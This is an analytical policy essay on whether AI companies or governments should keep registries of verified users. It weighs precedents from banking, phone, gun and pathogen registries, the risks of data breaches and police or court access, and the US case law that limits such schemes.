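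Studies of gun permits come closer to measuring whether a licensing system prevents harm. In 1995 Connecticut began requiring handgun buyers to get a permit, which meant applying to the police, passing a background check and taking a safety course. In a 2015 study, Kara Rudolph and colleagues compared the state with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted combination of other states whose gun homicide rates had followed a similar path before the law. They estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by about 40% over its first ten years.

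In 2020 Alexander McCourt and colleagues used a similar method on data up to 2017 and put the reduction at 28%. They also studied Missouri, which repealed its permit law in 2007, and estimated that the repeal increased gun homicides by 47%. The opposite results in the two states make coincidence less likely, but two states are still very few, and other changes in Connecticut or Missouri around the same time could have affected the results.

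The greater difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that a gun permit disqualifies some buyers, delays others and requires everyone to see a police officer. The studies can't isolate the effect, if any, of having a name on file. They are better evidence for vetting people before giving them something dangerous than for keeping a list of them afterwards.

A 1995 Canadian law required owners to list ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns, in a central registry by 2003. The government had predicted a net cost of C$2 million, but in 2002 the auditor general warned that the firearms programme as a whole would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. In 2012 Parliament ended registration for most long guns and ordered the records deleted, though owners still need a licence.

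Many of the thousands of daily police queries that the registry's supporters cited were automatic. Police computers checked the registry when an officer looked up an address or a person for another reason. The 63.9 million searches of American bank reports may also overstate deliberate use, since 61.4 million came from agencies that had built the reports into their own systems.

Caillin Langmann, an emergency physician, analysed Canadian homicides from 1974 to 2008 and found no significant benefit from the country's successive gun laws. This is weak evidence against registration in particular, because the long-gun registry had been fully in force for only about five of those years and owner licensing had begun at around the same time. Canada abandoned the registry without a clear measurement of what it had achieved.

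### Clearing people to work with dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program covers a much smaller group. Select agents are organisms and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A 2002 law requires the government to keep a list of them. Laboratories that want to possess, use or transfer anything on the list must register with the programme, which is run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture.

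The Federal Select Agent Program approves each registered laboratory and inspects it periodically, sometimes without warning. Each person who will have access also needs individual approval based on a security risk assessment. The programme explains that the FBI checks electronic records to find out whether the applicant is a "restricted person", a category that includes people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and citizens of certain countries. The assessment is mostly a search for disqualifying facts, and it can't reveal what someone intends to do.

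In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered laboratories and other organisations, and 8,902 people with active assessments. It denied access to 18 people. The refusal rate among people who applied that year must be higher than 18 in 8,902, because the 8,902 were not all new applicants. Some people who expected to fail presumably never applied.

The programme carried out 196 inspections that year, nearly one for each registered organisation. The organisations reported no thefts and nine losses. Staff recovered the material in one case, and the other eight turned out to be record-keeping errors. There were also 273 reports of possible releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. Officials shared 14 security matters with the FBI.

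These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many attacks the programme prevented. Thefts of dangerous pathogens are rare anyway, and regulators learn about many problems only because laboratories report them. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) proposed requiring reports of "discoveries", including cases in which an unregistered person or organisation finds a select agent it didn't know it had. Even this small and strict registry therefore doesn't list everyone who holds the pathogens.

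### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. At the time, federal rules on select agents mainly covered transfers between laboratories, and the government had no complete list of who possessed anthrax.

The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked with anthrax for years at the US Army's research institute in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

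If the FBI was right about Ivins, a registry of authorised people would have included the offender. He was an expert with a legitimate reason to use anthrax, and he kept working with it for several years after the new security assessments began. The assessments looked for facts such as convictions, and he had none that disqualified him. More vetting might have helped, since a panel of psychiatrists later concluded that his mental-health history should have kept him from getting access.

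Access records did help narrow the search. Investigators collected more than 1,000 anthrax samples from laboratories and compared their genetic features with those of the spores in the letters. The matches led to a flask in Ivins's care, and access records then helped identify the people to investigate, those who could have used it. Ivins had kept some of those records himself, since he was responsible for the flask.

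A list of suspects can also harm innocent people. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the same institute, before clearing him. The government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

Registries of vetted AI users could help with a similar search, if investigators first established which model an attacker had used and roughly when. They would be poor protection against a trusted security researcher who turned to crime. An AI company would need to keep monitoring approved users and store its activity logs where neither those users nor the administrators who admit them could alter the records.

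### How the four compare with AI

| Field | Size of the listed group | How easily an offender can avoid the record | What investigators do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Nearly every bank customer; 28.7 million reports in 2025 | Fairly easily for cash, but harder for large transfers | Mostly look up suspects, but also search the reports for new ones |
| Prepaid phones | Nearly every lawful user in most countries | Easily, with somebody else's SIM card or a foreign one | Trace a number; phone records can also allow trawling |
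| American guns | Everybody who buys from a licensed dealer | Fairly easily, through theft or a private sale | Trace one serial number |
| Select agents | 8,902 people in 2024 | With difficulty, because the material is scarce and hard to handle | Vet people in advance and narrow a list of suspects |

The same bank records can be used for both tracing and trawling. An investigator who looks up a named suspect is tracing. The IRS also takes part in teams across 94 federal court districts that read reports in search of new cases, which is trawling. IRS Criminal Investigation credits these teams with seizing assets worth $385.4 million over three years, so trawling does find some crime. To find it, the teams read reports on many people whom nobody had accused of anything, and a central database makes such searches much easier than they would be if the banks kept the records.

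A registry of everyone who uses a chatbot would resemble SIM registration, which has the weakest evidence of the four. The upper tiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security programmes are more like the Select Agent Program, because they vet a much smaller group.

But even a small AI registry can be as easy to avoid as phone registration. Someone refused by an AI company can download an open-weight model instead, if one is good enough for the task. The Select Agent Program is harder to avoid, because anyone it refuses still has to find a dangerous pathogen and keep it alive.

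## What does a registry expose about the people on it?

A registry exposes people mainly by attaching a verified name to what they have asked an AI system. Thieves may steal the records, police and courts may demand them, and officials may later use them for a new purpose. Hackers have already stolen identity documents that people submitted for online checks. Police requests for AI users' records are still rare but growing quickly. Much less evidence exists on whether registration would discourage people from asking lawful questions.

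### What a name adds to a log

Suppose the user of account 5208 asks a chatbot about the side effects of a drug for bipolar disorder, then asks for help applying for a job at a hospital, then asks whether an employer can see medical records. The activity log alone shows that an unknown person may have bipolar disorder. Someone who also has the identity record knows that the user is Anna Keller, 34, and could tell the hospital.

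Such questions are common. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations and put 5.7% of messages in a category covering health, fitness, beauty and self-care. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so roughly a billion a week fell into this category.

A conversation also tends to include the reason for the question. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* describes a man in Missouri who asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell that he had damaged some cars. Police found the conversation after he let them search his phone, and he later pleaded guilty. An innocent person who feared a false accusation might ask a similar question.

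Removing names from a log doesn't always make it anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at the New York Times worked out from the searches alone that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia. Identifying people this way takes work for each person, but anyone with both the registry and the logs could identify everybody at once.

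For security work, the log may endanger people other than the user. Suppose a tester hired by a hospital pastes in a list of the outdated software on the hospital's server. The log might not show whose server it is, but the tester's registry entry might name the hospital. The Cato Institute warns that records like these from thousands of customers would form a searchable collection of weak points, which a hacker or a dishonest employee could use to pick targets.

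Even without logs, a short list of names can be sensitive. A list of the 75 people at a security firm who are allowed to use a less restricted model would show a foreign intelligence service whose laptops to attack.

### Stolen identity documents

When the chat service Discord wrongly judged a user too young, the user could appeal by sending a photo of a government ID, which an outside contractor reviewed. According to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, Discord revealed on 3 October 2025 that hackers had broken into a service it used for customer support.

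Discord said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that "approximately 70,000 users" may have had ID photos exposed. Cyber Daily reported that the malware researcher vx-underground put the number of photos at 2,185,151. Discord called the larger numbers incorrect and part of an attempt to extort money from it. Both counts can describe the same theft only if users had sent an average of about 31 photos each. Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA, which denied that it had handled ID documents for Discord.

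The users affected by the Discord breach had sent in their documents to correct a company's mistake. AI companies run appeals too, and some of Anthropic's identity checks are meant to let flagged users clear themselves. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals for the first half of 2026, with 42,000 of the appeals successful. Those appeals did not necessarily require an ID. But if an AI company required one for every appeal, at that volume it could collect several times as many documents in six months as Discord says its breach exposed.

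A larger theft took place in South Korea, where a 2007 law made big websites verify people's identities before letting them post. In July 2011 hackers stole the records of about 35 million users of two services run by SK Communications, in a country of about 50 million people. The records included national identification numbers, which Koreans couldn't easily change. The law was one reason Korean companies collected these numbers, though not the only one.

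A thief may also use a stolen passport photo to open an AI account in the victim's name. Requiring a live selfie makes this harder, but it gives the company or its contractor an image of the user's face, and the user can't change their face after a breach as they could a password.

### What researchers found on Persona's server

Persona checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported finding readable source code for Persona's website on an open server. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that the code covered 269 kinds of check, including comparisons with watchlists and lists of politically prominent people, and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage.

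Persona replied that this was not a breach. Harris, the company's director of security, explained in *Post-incident review* (2026) that every visitor's browser downloads this code anyway, though normally in a compressed form that is hard to read. The server was for testing and held no customer data. Harris admitted that Persona had lacked a clear policy on publishing such files. Persona also told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

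One of the researchers then published an email exchange with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, in *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026). It concerned a service that Persona had run for OpenAI since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI began verifying organisations. Song wrote that the service compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, stored nothing and did not use faces. He added that companies often run such comparisons on people who haven't verified their identity. He denied that Persona sent any OpenAI data to FinCEN.

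Public records of the server's security certificates confirm when the service started, but vmfunc could not confirm Song's account of what the service did. Song also said OpenAI's policy allows one year before deletion, within Persona's own limit of three. OpenAI's guidance on organisation verification includes no deletion date.

Song disclosed that more than 99% of the matches from Persona's checks against watchlists and lists of politically prominent people flag the wrong person. Twenty entries cause more than 40% of these false matches, presumably because many people share those names. Song wrote that a falsely matched person typically can't open a financial account until someone resolves the match, and often runs into the same problem at the next company. His figures cover all of Persona's customers, and OpenAI's rate may be different. If AI companies adopt these checks widely, someone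 who shares a name with a listed person could lose access to several models at once without having done anything wrong.

Users also can't check whether a company deletes their documents. Early in 2026 Discord told users it deleted IDs quickly, in most cases immediately after confirming their age. Gioino found an earlier help page under which Persona could store them for up to seven days. Song said Persona had in fact deleted them immediately.

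### Ten stores or one

How likely is a breach if many companies keep identity records? Suppose each store has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, and that a breach at one makes a breach at another no more likely. The 2% is invented, but it is low enough that each company could honestly call its own store safe. The chance of at least one breach among ten stores is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in one year

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% over five years

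A government could instead keep everybody's records in one central store. The table compares the two arrangements for 10 million people, each registered once.

| | Ten separate stores | One central store |
|---|---|---|
| People in each store | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one breach in five years | 64% | 10% |
| People exposed by one breach | 1 million | 10 million |
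| Average number of people exposed per year | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Separate stores and a central store lose the same number of records on average, but separate stores have smaller, more frequent breaches, while a central store has a rare, enormous one. The chance of losing all 10 million records in the same year is 2% with a central store and negligible with separate stores.

Three changes to these assumptions would affect the comparison. Many people use several AI services, and someone who registers with three of them has about a 6% chance of exposure each year instead of 2%, which favours a central store. A central store would also be a much more valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, although its owner could spend more on protecting it. And if ten AI companies all send documents to the same contractor, their stores are not really separate, because a breach there could expose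 the customers of all ten.

A thief who breaks into an identity contractor's systems would find passports but not the prompts people wrote, which the AI company keeps. To learn what Keller asked, the thief would also have to break into the AI company's systems and match the two sets of records. That protection disappears if a single database holds both the identity records and the activity logs.

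### What police have asked AI companies for

In a case that became public in October 2025, an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, chatted with the administrator of websites for child sexual abuse material, who mentioned using ChatGPT and described some of his prompts and the replies. According to Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the government then obtained a warrant for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of whoever had entered those prompts, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect.

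This was the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, thinks it was narrow enough because the text was so specific that a false match was very unlikely. The warrant was used for tracing, much like the search for the made-up reference number in the earlier fraud case. She worries more about the next step, a warrant for everyone who asked about some topic. A request to Google for everyone who looked up a certain address might cover an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

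Such requests can multiply quickly, as they did at Google. American police began asking the company for data on everyone whose phone had been near a particular place at a particular time. These requests grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the US, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

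Police also use ordinary warrants for suspects they have already identified. Pfefferkorn mentions that the FBI obtained one suspect's prompts to Grok from its developer, xAI.

The companies publish counts of government requests. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024. The later figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

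| Period | Company | Requests for identity, payment or other account records | Requests for prompts and outputs | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | OpenAI | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| January–June 2025 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| July–December 2025 | Anthropic | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| January–June 2026 | OpenAI | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI's total rose more than elevenfold in 18 months, to 794, but is still tiny for a company of that size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed prompts or outputs from 84 accounts, about one for every 10 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. The counts exclude national security requests, which American companies may publish only as a range. OpenAI's range for the same six months was 0–249.

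Most requests are for account records rather than conversations, and a registry would help to answer these. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data in response to 146 of 224 such requests (65%), and Anthropic did so for 7 of 20. Neither company explains why it provided no data for the rest, though some requests may have been legally defective. If police learn that account records usually contain a checked passport, they will probably request them more often.

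AI companies may also go to the police themselves. According to Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε*, OpenAI alerts police when conversations suggest an immediate and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not alerted the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. Cases like this put pressure on companies to report more people. A verified name makes each report more useful to the police, but also more serious for someone the company has misunderstood.

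### Lawsuits

Courts can also give AI conversations to the other side in a private dispute. Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs (*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). In one, a teenager's ChatGPT conversations became evidence in a civil case, although his lawyer said they didn't affect the outcome. There are probably more cases, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect.

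The logs in these cases often came from the users' own phones and computers, according to Eleftheria Online. A registry adds nothing to logs obtained this way, because whoever has the device already knows whose it is. It matters more when the other side has to request the logs from the AI company. OpenAI (2026) has published a procedure for such requests and promises to notify users before disclosing anything, where notice is legal and appropriate.

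People may expect more protection than they have. In February 2026, an executive argued that his conversations with Claude were as confidential as those with a lawyer. A federal judge disagreed, partly because Claude is not a lawyer, Digital Trends reported.

A lawsuit can expose the records of users who have nothing to do with it. Several news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and a court in New York ordered it to give their lawyers about 20 million ChatGPT logs, as Notebookcheck's *Court ruling against OpenAI* reported. OpenAI was to remove identifying details first, which limits the harm, but the AOL case shows why this may not fully work. For several months in 2025, an order in the same dispute also made OpenAI keep conversations that its users had deleted, so a court can override a company's promise to delete records.

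### New uses for old records

Function creep is the use of a record for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. It often happens without a break-in, because officials already have the records or the power to demand them.

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and a wearable device that recorded which people had been close to each other, to help trace Covid-19 infections. The government assured the public that it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when about 78% of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, Parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. People had joined on the understanding that police would not have the data, even for a good purpose such as solving a murder.

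American tax records are a more recent example. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and for years the government encouraged them to. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked about some 1.28 million people that summer, and the IRS supplied around 47,000 addresses before a federal judge halted the sharing in November.

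An AI registry could invite similar requests. If it records nationality, immigration officials could ask for a list of foreign users. If it records a stated purpose, a government that objects to some kind of research could use the registry to find the people who do it. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or a person's immigration status.

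Governments try to identify people for what they say. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* describes subpoenas from the US Justice Department. A lawyer for one Reddit user said that some of her client's posts were little more than an expletive followed by "ICE", and that the subpoena didn't specify which post had drawn the government's attention. The department declined to comment. Reddit lets people post under invented names, so investigators may have to trace a user through an email or internet address. With a verified registry, the company could give investigators the name directly.

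None of this proves that the same would happen to a registry of AI users. A small list of companies that train very large models contains little that an immigration officer or a tax inspector would want. The risk grows with the number of ordinary people on the list and the number of facts recorded about each.

### Do people ask less when they feel watched?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear being recorded. It's hard to study because researchers have to work out what people would otherwise have done. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Two well-known studies compared people's behaviour before and after his revelations.

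In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media. Views dropped by roughly a fifth after the revelations of June 2013. They had been rising before then and tended to fall afterwards, which suggested a lasting effect. Penney did not find the same pattern in articles on less sensitive subjects.

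Interest in terrorism also follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so some of the later fall in traffic may have been a return to normal. Penney removed the article on Hamas from his main analysis because fighting in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic, but other articles could have had smaller spikes. His data also left out views on mobile phones, whose use was growing at the time. This omission should have affected the comparison articles too, but perhaps not equally.

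An early version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews and the MIT economist Catherine Tucker, covered Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They paid people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out. In the US, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2% relative to the others. In other countries, people also searched less for terms that were only personally sensitive.

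This effect is small, and Google's public data makes it harder to interpret. Google publishes a term's relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so a term can appear to decline because people are searching more for other things. A user who switched to another search engine would also look the same as one who stopped asking, even though someone who gets the answer elsewhere is harmed much less.

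Together, the studies make some chilling effect likely but leave its size uncertain. Even a small effect could matter for AI. A 2% drop in those billion weekly health and self-care messages would mean about 20 million fewer questions a week. Some people would ask a doctor or use a search engine instead, and others wouldn't ask anyone.

The studies also measured reactions to secret surveillance by an intelligence agency, which may frighten people more than a company's identity check or less than an official list of users. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI users. The Free Press Journal reported that some users announced they were cancelling or switching to a competitor when Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026, but people who post about cancelling are not a representative sample. An AI company could learn more by comparing the topics users raise before and after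 it asks them for an ID, although the later data would omit users who left rather than comply.

The Cato Institute predicts, without offering data, that security researchers, academics and journalists will stop asking how attacks work if they know their questions are being recorded for possible government review. Supporters of registration can't easily dismiss this prediction, because they expect the same knowledge to deter offenders. If a registry does deter offenders, it will probably deter some journalists too, and offenders have more reason than journalists do to switch to an open-weight model.

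### What registration adds to an ordinary account

One reply to these worries is that AI companies already know who most of their users are. Police can ask OpenAI for a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history, and they usually get some of it. If a user pays with a personal bank card, registration would help the police little, since they could already get the name from the bank.

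A registry would matter more to people who use a free account under an invented name. Most have no special reason to hide their identity, but some do, such as a woman asking how to leave a violent husband who reads her email, or an employee wondering whether to report a crime at work. An invented name can hide them from a casual snoop or a thief who steals a list of accounts, but a determined investigator could still trace them through their internet address.

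Registration also gives thieves something new to steal. A bank can replace a stolen card in a few days, but it's much harder to recover from the theft of a passport scan, a date of birth and a photo of someone's face, particularly when other companies accept them as proof of identity.

Being able to link accounts through a shared passport helps investigators but reduces everyone else's privacy. Someone may have a work account, a private account and an old one under a nickname, and want to keep them separate. Registration would let a company hand over all three together.

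A legal duty to register users would also prevent a company from choosing to hold less data about them. Google reduced the demands for location data by no longer storing it in a form it could search. An AI company can similarly delete logs early or ask users for fewer details. But if the law required it to keep verified identities for several years, it would have to do so even if it thought the risk to its users was too great.

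## What limits does the law set?

American and European law would probably both allow a registry of the few people who want a model's most dangerous capabilities. Both would make it hard for a government to collect what every user asks. The law is much less clear on the case in between, a list containing only the verified names of all users. No high court appears to have ruled on an AI registry, so lawyers have to argue from cases about mail, bank records, phone data and company owners.

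The US Constitution restrains governments rather than companies. OpenAI can demand a passport without raising a constitutional question, but a law that forced it to do so would raise several. European data protection law binds companies too. (Whether Congress has given any American agency the power to require a registry is a separate matter, tied up with a dispute over export controls.)

### Having to ask for your mail

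In 1962 Congress ordered the Post Office to hold back unsealed foreign mail that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless the card was returned within 20 days. At first the card also let people ask for similar publications in future, and the Post Office kept a list of those who did. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued instead of returning the card for his copy of the *Peking Review*. Officials treated the lawsuit as a sign that he wanted such mail and stopped holding his back. He then objected to being on their list.

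In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lamont could have received his magazine by returning a card, but the Court held that the government could not require him to request it. The Court thought the requirement was "almost certain to have a deterrent effect", particularly on people such as teachers without secure jobs. It cited no measurements of this kind of effect, which later studies tried to supply. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, this was the first case to recognise a right to receive information. The Court didn't rule on the list itself, because the Post Office had stopped keeping it about two months earlier.

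A law that made people register before using a chatbot would put an official step between them and lawful information, as the mail rule in Lamont's case did. But officials in that case picked out mail for its political message, whereas an AI registry would apply whatever the user's opinions. The government's lawyers also expressly declined to claim a public interest that could justify a real restriction on speech. A government defending an AI registry would surely cite cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the registry covered only a special model for security work, people who refused to join could still ask the ordinary model most of their questions.

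The comparison also assumes that someone who uses a model is receiving information in the legal sense. That seems right for a question about a drug's side effects, since the user reads the answer much as they would a leaflet. It may not matter that the model has no free-speech rights. Justice William Brennan pointed out in *Lamont* that the addressees were relying on their own rights, so the Court didn't have to decide whether a foreign government's propaganda was protected. The argument is weaker when a user tells an AI agent to break into a network, because the user wants action rather than information.

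Courts have barely begun to deal with this. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. Her decision doesn't bind other courts.

### Lists of members and donors

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to produce its records. The NAACP handed over nearly all of them, including the names of its officers, but withheld its membership lists, and the court fined it $100,000.

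In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to disclose its members' names. Members whose names had come out had lost their jobs and received threats, so forced disclosure would discourage others from joining. Alabama also had no real use for the names, because it could decide whether the organisation had to register without them.

Most chatbot users don't belong to a group just by having an account, so this ruling would give them little direct help. It could protect a union or a campaign group whose registry entry names the people who share its account. The distinction between officers and members also fits AI registries quite well. New York asks developers to name their owners and a contact person, and demanding the names of everyone who uses their models would be far more intrusive.

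A more recent case bears more directly on who should hold the list. California required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their largest donors, to help his office detect fraud. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, but the state hardly ever used the donor lists to start an investigation, and it could have asked for the names later if it suspected a charity. The office had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms on its website.

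A central government list of AI users would have much the same weaknesses. A registry that stays with the company until police ask about one account resembles the alternative that the Court preferred. But the donors had a right of association that ordinary AI users would struggle to claim, so a court might demand less from the government in a case about users.

### Age checks

Supporters of identity checks have a better precedent in Texas. A 2023 law there requires certain commercial websites with sexual content to verify that visitors are at least 18, for example with a government ID. The websites objected that adults have a right to see this material and that the check makes it harder for them to do so.

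The outcome depended largely on how strictly the Court tested the law. Under "strict scrutiny", a government must show a compelling reason for its law and use the least restrictive means. Governments nearly always lose under this test. Under "intermediate scrutiny", the law must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

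In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld, 6–3, a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual content. The Court reasoned that states may keep children away from this material and that checking age is an ordinary way to do so, as it is for alcohol. It concluded that the burden on adults was incidental and that they have no First Amendment right to avoid an age check. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court applied a more stringent test to a federal law on online sexual content in 2004. In a dissent reported by SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the Court should again apply strict scrutiny because the Texas law impedes adults' access to speech that the Constitution protects for them, and does so based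 on the speech's content.

A government could argue that it may stop criminals from getting help with hacking, and that checking identity is an ordinary way to do that. But a passport doesn't show whether its holder plans a crime, whereas a date of birth settles whether Texas may turn a visitor away. A court could therefore reasonably view vetting for security work, which requires more than an ID, more favorably than an ID check for every user.

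The Texas law also forbids websites to keep identifying information after the check, whereas a registry exists to keep it. Most of what people ask an ordinary chatbot is lawful for everyone, so checking every user would burden a lot of speech to catch a few offenders. *Paxton* probably makes a narrow scheme easier to defend but doesn't help a general one much.

### When can the police see the records?

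The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge. But for a long time, the Supreme Court held that looking at a company's records about a customer wasn't a search of that customer.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers and others challenged a law requiring banks to keep customer records and report large cash transactions. The Court upheld the law. It held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see them. It also upheld the reporting duty, but held that the depositors who had sued couldn't challenge it because none claimed to have made a transaction large enough to be reported. Two justices in the majority warned that a much wider reporting duty would raise serious questions, because people's payments can reveal their beliefs and associations.

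Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still had obtained them from his banks with subpoenas, which are easier to get than a warrant. The Court reasoned that he had given the information to his banks voluntarily and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

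Under these two rulings, a law that made AI companies verify their users and keep the names would not be a search, and police could ask for a name without a warrant. If the doctrine also covered prompts, police could read a person's questions about their marriage without a warrant, just as they can read bank deposit slips.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) makes that unlikely. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The records showed his location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held that this was a search, because such records reveal far more than cheques do. It also rejected the idea that he had shared them voluntarily, since people can hardly manage without a phone.

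The Court extended this reasoning in June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect, so they got a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied the data without names. The police narrowed the list, obtained more data on the remaining phones, and narrowed it again. Google then gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

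In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search, even though they obtained only two hours of Chatrie's movements. The government argued that he had chosen to switch on the location service. The Court replied that almost everything people do on a phone involves switching something on. It compared the data to a personal journal, and to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

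Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, derive two questions from the decision: how sensitive is the data, and did the customer share it because they wanted the company to have it? Prompts are easily sensitive enough. The question about purpose is harder. Someone who sends an email wants a friend to read it, and the email company only carries it. Someone who writes to a chatbot wants the AI company's model to process the message, so the government could argue the company is the intended recipient. But people who use a maps app also want the company's software to use their location, and few of them want its staff to look at it. Chatbot users probably feel the same way about their prompts.

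An identity record differs from an activity log because the user shows a passport precisely so that the company can examine it, and because a name and address alone reveal much less than a year of conversations. The identity record would therefore probably come under *Miller*, and the activity log under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. Police could then learn fairly easily who owns an account, but would need a warrant to read what the owner wrote.

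This is still a prediction. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), before *Chatrie*, that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer, cites the case as a sign of how aggressively some courts still apply the third-party doctrine. A prompt resembles a search query at least as much as it resembles a location record. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests*, defence lawyers may now try to extend *Chatrie* to search histories. The earlier ruling that an executive's conversations with Claude lacked the confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer doesn't settle the matter either, since police may need a warrant even for a document without that protection.

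AI companies' contracts could also affect these legal limits. The National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) explains that Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself, would ask who owns the data under property law, statutes and the company's terms. If other justices adopted his approach, the wording of the terms of service on who owns a prompt could matter a good deal.

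*Chatrie* also leaves the law on trawling open. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider each stage of the warrant. At the later stages, the police chose which phones to examine further and which users Google should name, with very little guidance from the judge. A warrant to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain poison would raise the same difficulty. If the company had a verified registry, the police could put a reliable name to every account on the list, so it would be even more important for a judge to limit the list beforehand.

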